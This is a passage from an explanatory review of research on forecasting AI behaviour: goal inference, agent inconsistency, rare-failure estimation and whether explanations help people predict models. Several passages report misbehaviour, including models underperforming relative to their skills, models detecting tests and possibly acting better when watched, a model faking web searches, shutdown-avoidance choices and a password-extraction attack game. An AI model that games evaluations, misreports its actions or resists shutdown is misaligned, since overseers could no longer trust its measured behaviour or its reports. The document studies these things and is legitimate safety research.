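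Theorem 3, by contrast, shows that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision, no matter how much she knows about the AI's past. Theorem 4 covers a case in between, where the AI and the observer both know how common each kind of patient is in the new environment but not why this has changed. In the paper's example, the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have blood pressure 1, up from 40%. The theorem's bounds aren't tight, so the AI may be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it.

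Bellot and colleagues also weaken their assumptions about the AI, with these results for the medical example:

| What the observer knows | Lower bound on treatment 1's advantage | Lower bound on treatment 0's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fixed at 1, beliefs correct in training, goal known | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
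| Older population, 90% with blood pressure 1 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The figures for slightly wrong beliefs come from random sampling. Shifting each probability by the full 0.1 gives −0.60 and −0.90. In the proxy row, the AI's own measure of health counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy. Even raising this to 100% would not restore the original −0.40, because the AI might also count some sick patients as healthy.

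### Fairness and harm as the system sees them

The same method gives mixed results on questions about what a system expected its decision to do. The paper counts a decision as fair to someone if, in the AI's own model, the expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, such as the other sex. Theorem 5 shows that an observer can never establish from behaviour that a system regards its decision as unfair, or that it regards it as nearly fair, because the possible values of the difference the AI expects always span a range that has a width of 1 and includes zero. If the average utility for the person's actual group is 0.7, for example, the difference could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

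Harm is easier to analyze. The paper says a treatment harms a patient if she does not recover with it but would have recovered with the alternative. The limits printed in Theorem 6 for expected harm can't be right under this definition. If both treatments cure everyone, expected harm is 0, but the printed lower limit is 1.

The correct limits follow from the recovery rates. The share of patients harmed is at least the alternative's recovery rate minus the chosen treatment's, and at most the smaller of the alternative's recovery rate and the chosen treatment's failure rate. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 therefore harms between 0% and 40% of the original patients. (In the table of types, it harms type 3, or 20%.) But a system that chose a treatment with a 20% recovery rate over one with 90% would have to expect to harm between 70% and 80% of patients. The claim in the paper's introduction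 that behaviour alone cannot reveal perceived harm is therefore too strong.

### Systems that don't do their best

The assumption of optimal choice is open to testing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully language models use the abilities they have. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors of about 10%. A separate test established how accurately the same model could measure a block when that was its only job. The score is

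(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose choosing blocks at random gives towers of 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's own measuring skill would give 17 cm. If the model builds towers of 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

Most of the eight models scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The tests show that a system can know how to reach its goal and still not do it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close enough to 1 that the difference may be due to chance. Today's models may score differently, since the tests date from March and April 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

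Bellot and colleagues allow for this by requiring the preference gap to exceed a margin λ instead of zero, but they don't specify λ. They also note that developers might train a system never to take actions that meet some definition of harm, whatever the expected utility. Such training could make the system easier to predict in one respect, since an observer could rule out those actions without knowing the system's other beliefs.

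### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows the system's utility, but in practice she may have to infer it from its behavior. A program that loses every game of chess may be playing badly or losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this ambiguity is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). The observer in their paper knows an agent's entire policy, so she can already predict everything it does in its present environment. She wants to split the policy into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, the more or less rational process that turns wants into actions.

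They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Three of the possible explanations are trivial:

- The agent wants nothing and follows fixed habits.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and succeeds.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does, and always picks the worst action.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits doesn't rule out these trivial explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and by that measure the trivial ones are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of the policy itself. A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate. They argue this last point informally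 and label it a conjecture, and all the results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about human preferences, conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what agents are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and can't get these assumptions from behaviour. Developers know more about an AI system, including its code and the reward used to train it, than the observer knows about a person. But as the proxy example shows, a system may not pursue exactly what its training rewarded.

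The ambiguity does not affect forecasts in familiar situations, where all the explanations predict the same actions, but it matters when the situation changes. For example, given ten times as long to think, the losing chess program should lose less often if it was trying to win, but keep losing if it was trying to lose.

### How much a goal helps a forecaster

Following Dennett, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that a goal helps to predict its behaviour, without asking which goal is the true one. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no theory gives each direction 50% and averages 1 bit of surprise per move. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese, and fits its level of competence to the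 data, gives the cheese side 80% and averages 0.72 bits. Assuming the goal therefore reduces the average surprise by 0.28 bits per move, or 0.19 in the natural logarithms that the paper uses. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit (0.69), and so does one that always runs away from it, because the goal is equally useful for predicting both.

They also tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, optimal agents scored lower because more behaviors counted as success. Knowing an agent's goal therefore helps a forecaster predict its next action less when the goal is easy to achieve than when it is hard.

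The score depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. If goals can refer to the system's own actions, any system without randomness gets the maximum score, so scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes would be pointless. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that a goal may predict well in the situations tested and fail in others.

According to Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also identifies vague goals and settings with several agents as difficulties.

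In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) share the doubts raised in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* about relying on behaviour alone. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

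An observer who knew only the goal would have had no reason to expect this. The model may have believed that the key was useful, had a tendency to collect keys for their own sake, or been distracted. These explanations fit the same moves but predict different reactions if someone tells the model that the key does nothing.

### Looking inside the system

An observer who can set a system many different goals can sometimes infer from its choices how likely it thinks various outcomes are. For example, she could let it choose between a goal it reaches if a treatment works and one it reaches if a coin lands heads. If it picks the treatment, it presumably gives the treatment more than a 50% chance of working. *General agents contain world models (2025)* describes a way to recover a model of the environment from an agent's policy, and suggests using it to debug agents. But *World Models in Pieces*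 (2026) proves that when an agent isn't reliably competent at the goals in question, a recovered model can make its behaviour look sensible and still misdescribe the environment.

An observer could also ask the system what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave this out of their analysis and note that the system's answer may not match its later actions.

If the observer in the medical example could see directly which of the two models the AI uses, her uncertainty would disappear. She would only have to compare 20% with 80%, or 80% with 40%. The argument from skill concerns a different problem, in which the observer has all the relevant facts but can't do the calculation. Extra skill wouldn't help in the medical example, because even a superhuman doctor who knew exactly how every patient would respond wouldn't know which treatment the AI expects to work.

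Some evidence suggests that such insight is possible. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from their model's internal activity and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that map. The map was approximate even though the model could see the whole grid. This is also a reason to doubt that real systems have entirely correct beliefs in familiar surroundings.

Comparing two treatments is easy, but in a complex domain such as chess, an observer might know everything a system believes and wants and still be unable to work out which action it will take.

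## Different actions from the same system on the same task

An observer with a copy of a chess engine can predict its next move by running the copy. This method often fails for a language-model agent, even if the observer also knows everything the agent believes and wants, because the agent may act differently when given the same task twice.

### Sampling, rounding and drift

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

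P(token) ∝ exp(score / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If two tokens are far ahead of the rest and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

Even at temperature zero, which should make every run identical, outputs can differ because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. The order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling and how its chips schedule the work. The differences are tiny, but they change the output when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

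One changed token can lead to a different action, and small differences then grow. If two runs have a 2% chance of diverging at each step, 36% of pairs are still identical after 50 steps and 2% after 200. Once one run has opened a test file and the other has opened an error log, they have different information, so they may keep diverging without any further randomness.

An engineer who recorded every random draw and the exact order of the arithmetic could replay a finished run. Nobody has those records before the run, so even a complete understanding of the agent gives only probabilities. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of running the tests, a 20% chance of opening a file and a 10% chance of searching the web. The best possible forecaster always predicts the tests and is right 70% of the time. A forecaster who runs a copy once and predicts the same action is right only 54% of the time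 (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). No forecaster can average less than 1.16 bits of surprise on this choice.

### Five runs of every task

To measure how much agents vary, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks five times each. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier checks had found errors in them.

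They set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't have that setting and ran on their defaults, so random sampling may explain some of their variation. Web pages can also change between runs.

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails at a task. If *p* is the share of its runs that succeed, then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

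With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or never, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent with a random 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs sometimes agree by luck.

Two further scores compare the actions in each pair of runs:

consistency of action types = 1 − average JSD(P, Q)

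consistency of order = 1 − average [edits needed / length of the longer run]

P and Q are the shares of each type of action in the two runs. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if these shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no type of action in common. The edits are the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of actions into the other. Suppose an agent looks up the booking, checks the refund policy, pays the refund and writes to the customer. In another run, it checks the policy before looking up the booking. The shares are identical, so JSD is 0 and the first score is 1. Turning one list of four actions into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 0.5.

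All the models had low outcome consistency, so agents that could solve a task often failed at it on another attempt. They were much more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. An observer could therefore predict the kinds of action an agent would take in a run fairly well, but its next action less well.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more. Another possible reason is that the outcome score treats failing every time as perfectly consistent, and weak models fail every time more often.

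The paper's overall reliability score combines consistency with two other qualities, one of which is how well an agent handles rephrased instructions and faulty tools. Over 24 months of model releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. These results come from two benchmarks, with one way of connecting the models to tools on each, so other set-ups might give different results.

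The remaining quality, which Rabanser and colleagues call "predictability", is how well an agent's confidence tracks its success. They measured it by asking the agent after each task how confident it was. An agent can be well calibrated in this sense even if nobody can predict any of its steps. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, which helps users decide when to check an agent's work.

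### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Repeated runs also show whether a system goes wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is their term for the share of the error that comes from variance.

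Suppose a coding task has two automatic tests. One agent always passes test A and never passes test B, while another passes each test half the time. Both fail half the tests on average, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5. The first agent's failures are much easier to forecast because it fails test B every time.

They ran models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But when they compared runs on the same question, errors were still more random in the longer runs, although accuracy was similar.

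In the Qwen3 model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Together with the results on smaller agents, this makes it doubtful that increasing size alone will make models consistent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026) objects, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that their paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning, and that no result from its experiments could have supported conclusions about future alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested.

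The arithmetic supports the complaint about the word "incoherence". For a single pass-or-fail test that an agent passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is *p*. An agent that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% scores 0.1, although their results vary equally from run to run. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, the author has since suggested a narrower label, something like error consistency across samples.

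The break-in at Hugging Face also fits the conclusion poorly, because about 700 agents worked on the same unintended project for days. But those agents were in contact with one another, while Hägele and colleagues studied separate runs. Their measurements are useful for forecasting how errors vary on tasks with a known right answer, but not for estimating how likely a system is to have a wrong goal.

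### Forecasting how often

Randomness that makes single actions unpredictable can still leave their frequency predictable, as with dice. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting a customer's files in any one run. In 1,000 tests, the chance of seeing this at least once is

1 − 0.99999^1,000 ≈ 1%

If a system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking a particular action on each run, we should expect that action ten times in a million runs after release. The chance that it never happens is about 1 in 22,000, but nobody can say in which runs it will happen.

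Seeing no deletions in 1,000 tests is therefore weak evidence. Even at a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 deletions in a million runs, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,000 tests. The count of ten also varies more if the runs aren't independent. If agents copy one another or share a faulty tool, an average of ten deletions per million runs could mean a hundred in one batch of a million and none in the next nine batches.

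If an act is common enough, developers can forecast its rate by counting how often it occurs in tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this. Researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then did the same for real use after the model's release.

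Over three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the outcome. The worst of these was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

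High correlations are also easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. But for rates that changed by at least half, the simulation came closer in 8 of 11 cases.

### Extending a line to rarer cases

Counting stops working when an act is too rare to appear in the test. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get round this by measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure. A query that produced a safe answer this time may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. Their method has five steps:

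1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can come from the model's own token probabilities or from sampling many answers.
2. Convert *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Rank the queries by score. Out of 1,000 queries, the highest represents roughly the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest the top 1 in 100.
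4. Plot the logarithm of these fractions against the scores of the ten highest queries, and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a line in many cases.
5. Extend the line to 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability.

A straight line means that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in *n* bring it to 2.25 and then 1.69, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is 10^−1.69, or about 2%. A developer who had seen no harmful answers could learn from this that one query would probably produce them fairly often.

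Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the probability of a particular harmful answer were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. But 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors accounts for much of that average. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time.

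The method did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as whether to avoid being switched off, with an average error of 0.05 in the worst-case probability. The error rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where the model had not favoured the bad option under any of the test prompts. The option a model chooses may also differ from the action it would take.

### Rare outputs and a model's internals

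A different approach estimates a rare output's probability from how the model computes that output. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models at temperature zero, so the reply varied only with the input. They chose single tokens that the models produced on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed the estimation methods only 65,536 runs.

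One family of methods, importance sampling, generates rare events more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs containing a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. We could include the word in half of our test inputs and count each misbehaviour as 1/500,000 of a case. If 30% of the inputs with the word cause misbehaviour, a few hundred runs are enough to estimate the overall rate of 3 in 10 million.

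The method that uses internals relies on the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the final step and split each recording into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent. With 65,536 recordings, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the rare token.

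Importance sampling was more accurate, though both methods beat plain sampling. Using activations avoids the need to find an input that causes the failure. For some programs, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, it is practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but easy to estimate the probability of that output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searching for inputs often produced an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. The activation method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Parulekar and Liu propose approaching the rare event in stages. For example, if each of nine stages keeps one in ten of the cases from the stage before, the final probability is one in a billion. Their method was often more accurate, but the activation method's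 overestimates scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily.

These experiments used models with one to four layers and single-token outputs. A harmful plan takes thousands of tokens and depends on how the world responds. Work on larger models mostly does not examine their internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), for instance, estimates how often prompts make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, and covers two frontier models.

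### Changed inputs and recognised tests

All these forecasts depend on the inputs used to make them. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, but note that attackers will adapt and people will find new uses for a model. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied a game where users try to extract a password from a model. When they drew the test prompts from only the mildest kind of attack, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

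The forecast can fail even if the inputs don't change, because a small test may contain no inputs of a rare but dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

A system that acts differently when tested causes a more basic problem. Williams and colleagues had a model classify records of its conversations by whether they came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, the tester measures the wrong rate, and extrapolating that rate more accurately doesn't help.

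Building tests from real conversations reduces this problem. Williams and colleagues found that the model identified such tests as tests about as rarely as it mistook real use for a test. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet after release. This would cover a model that behaves well only in training, but it requires a definition of catastrophe so strict that no harmless output could meet it by accident, and estimation methods that work on much larger models.

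### Making a system vary less

Some ways of reducing variation need no training. Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging ten cut it to a tenth. This takes ten times the computing, and it suits answers better than actions, because an agent that has already sent an email can't average it with nine others. Lowering the temperature takes less computing, but an agent may be most accurate at a temperature above zero.

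Consistency can also lower performance when users can check results and try again. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Given five attempts per task, the variable agent solves 97% of tasks at least once, and the consistent one still solves 50%. But the variable agent succeeds on all five attempts on only 3% of tasks. Training away the variation would therefore help an unsupervised agent that gets one attempt, but could hurt a coding assistant whose work is easy to test.

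Training can also aim to make a model's risks predictable instead of making its behaviour identical. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a set of training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They used the small set to forecast the worst cases in the large one, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The model's replies could still vary from run to run, but its worst risks followed the straight line more closely.

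A model can also become easier to forecast by misbehaving more consistently. In an early version of the training, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this by blocking changes that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. With that safeguard, the worst-case risk fell about as much as it did under ordinary safety training.

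The effect on performance depended on the method they used. In a simple navigation game, the trained agent's average score rose by 27%, but their first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the model's replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal but reduced the squared error by a factor of only 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the systems companies now use as agents.

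## Whether explanations help people predict

Training a model to be easier to predict changes the model. A less drastic approach is to leave it unchanged and explain it to people, in the hope that they can then predict what it will do.

Researchers test this with a simple experiment. They show someone a system's answer to one question and ask what it will answer to a second, related question. The second question is usually a counterfactual, meaning the original with something changed, such as the same patient ten years older. People make these predictions with and without an explanation of the first answer, and the score is the difference:

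simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction matters because many answers are easy to guess. If a program approves a loan for someone earning £50,000, hardly anyone needs an explanation to predict that it will approve an otherwise identical applicant earning £60,000. Because people are slow and expensive to test, many recent studies use a language model as the predictor instead.

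### Early experiments

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict how a program would classify short texts or rows of a table. They found clear benefits in very few cases. In one of these, LIME, which fits a simple formula to a program's behaviour around one input, helped with the tables. People's ratings of an explanation didn't indicate whether it helped them predict.

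In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with about 3,800 participants, using models that estimated apartment prices from either two or eight facts. Some participants could see the model's formula and others couldn't. People predicted the model's estimates best when they could see a formula with two facts, presumably because they could do the sum themselves. But they were no more inclined to follow those estimates, and people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake.

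In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model is asked whether dolphins swim and answers yes, "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right. Chen and colleagues found that explanations often led to wrong predictions of this kind, and that plausible-sounding explanations were no more reliable than others. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not fix the problem. The study didn't measure how accurately people predicted without explanations, so its results don't show how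 much the explanations helped.

### Small gains for people

Hong and Roth (2026) made both measurements in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted how it would answer a follow-up, such as one about a sports car. The study used 50 starting questions, each with seven follow-ups written in different ways.

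With explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. A difference this small could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently" improve accuracy for people, but accuracy didn't change for one kind of follow-up and fell slightly for another. Schuff and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy with their questionnaire.

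The volunteers' comments suggest when explanations help. Some correctly applied a rule from the explanation that also covered the follow-up. Others were distracted by details that sounded relevant. One volunteer read an explanation comparing mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

Language models gained far more than people did from the same kinds of explanation, about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Studies that use models as predictors can show that an explanation contains useful information, but they are a poor guide to how much it would help people.

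### What a model's own explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them from real records. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. The cases in each pair differed in at most two respects. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

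Their score divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations eliminate. If explanations raise accuracy from 75% to 83%, they eliminate 8 of the 25 percentage points of error, a normalised gain of 32%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. The average gain across all the models was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas.

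Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer would score 78% for one model and 91% for another, whereas explanations achieved about 35% for both. So most of the shortfall must have other causes.

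Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models). They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original's workings. If explanations help by revealing how a particular model decides, the replacement should have removed most of the benefit.

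In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar with three smaller models answering questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared several kinds of explanation by how many more answers each kind helped a language model predict exactly.

| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before its answer | 18 to 24 |
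| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification the model wrote afterwards | 3 to 4 |
| A fluent paraphrase of the most influential evidence | about 2 |
| The single most influential word | about 0 |

Reasoning written by the model Llama 3 raised accuracy by 24 points for predicting Llama 3 and by an average of 18 points for predicting the other two models. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from information about the passage rather than about Llama 3. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. Anyone who knows this can predict that a competent model won't give a founding date for the office.

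This help is real, but it probably won't be much use when a system does something its observers would never have considered. To predict such an action, they need to know how the system differs from others that could do the same task.

### Explanations drawn from a model's activations

Researchers can look at a model's activations instead of asking it to explain itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking at activations helps with prediction.

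An AI investigator first looked for odd behaviour in a model's replies, then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 was explaining a program, and in 26 of 30 replies it gave the wrong output range for a function that generated random numbers. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the investigator changed only those names, to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

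Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments as questions with known answers. The predictor, the language model Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools: one that answers questions about the activations, one that describes them in ordinary language, or one that breaks them down into labelled features.

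None of the tools helped the predictor make better predictions. On 1,294 questions about Gemma 3, all the differences were close to zero in every setting the researchers tried. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor.

The reason may be that the tools' outputs usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever a claim that one caused the other. The tool that writes descriptions produced such a claim for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Without one, a reader can't tell from the output whether changing the feature would change the behaviour.

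This failure is narrower than it may seem. The same kinds of tool have helped investigators discover secrets that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, because a hidden word stands out when nothing in the conversation mentions it. The predictor also wasn't allowed to alter the activations and observe the effect, since that would have been close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to a model can simply try the edited prompt. They offer their test as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so.

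The test also leaves out behaviour that changes for no apparent reason, such as when a trivial edit turns a story's heroine from Sarah into Anna. More capable models showed fewer behaviours with a clear, concrete cause. If that trend continues, short explanations of this sort may cover less of what the strongest systems do.

Training worked better than tools: after practising on thousands of these questions about themselves, models became much better at predicting how edits would change their own answers. But they still did no better than Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation alone. A second model, trained on the same data about the first, predicted the first model's answers as well as the first model did. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of the privileged self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. The results don't strictly conflict, because Mayne and colleagues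 compared written explanations rather than trained yes-or-no predictions. But any advantage models have in explaining themselves seems to be small.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

An explanation would have to make someone a better chess player to help them predict a much stronger one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to do this with four of the world's best grandmasters, including current and former world champions.

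AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for "concepts" in it, by which they mean compact pieces of knowledge that help with a task. They represented each concept as a list of numbers *v*. The higher the dot product of *v* and the network's activations *z* for a position, the more strongly the concept is present in that position.

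They found and selected the concepts in four steps:

1. They took a position and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered and rejected.
2. They looked for a *v* that satisfied v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected) at every step of the continuation. Of the possible answers, they took the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of its numbers to zero. (For a plan that works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.)
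3. They kept only concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from games between people.
4. They showed examples of each concept to another AI system that didn't know it, and kept the concepts that helped this system to improve.

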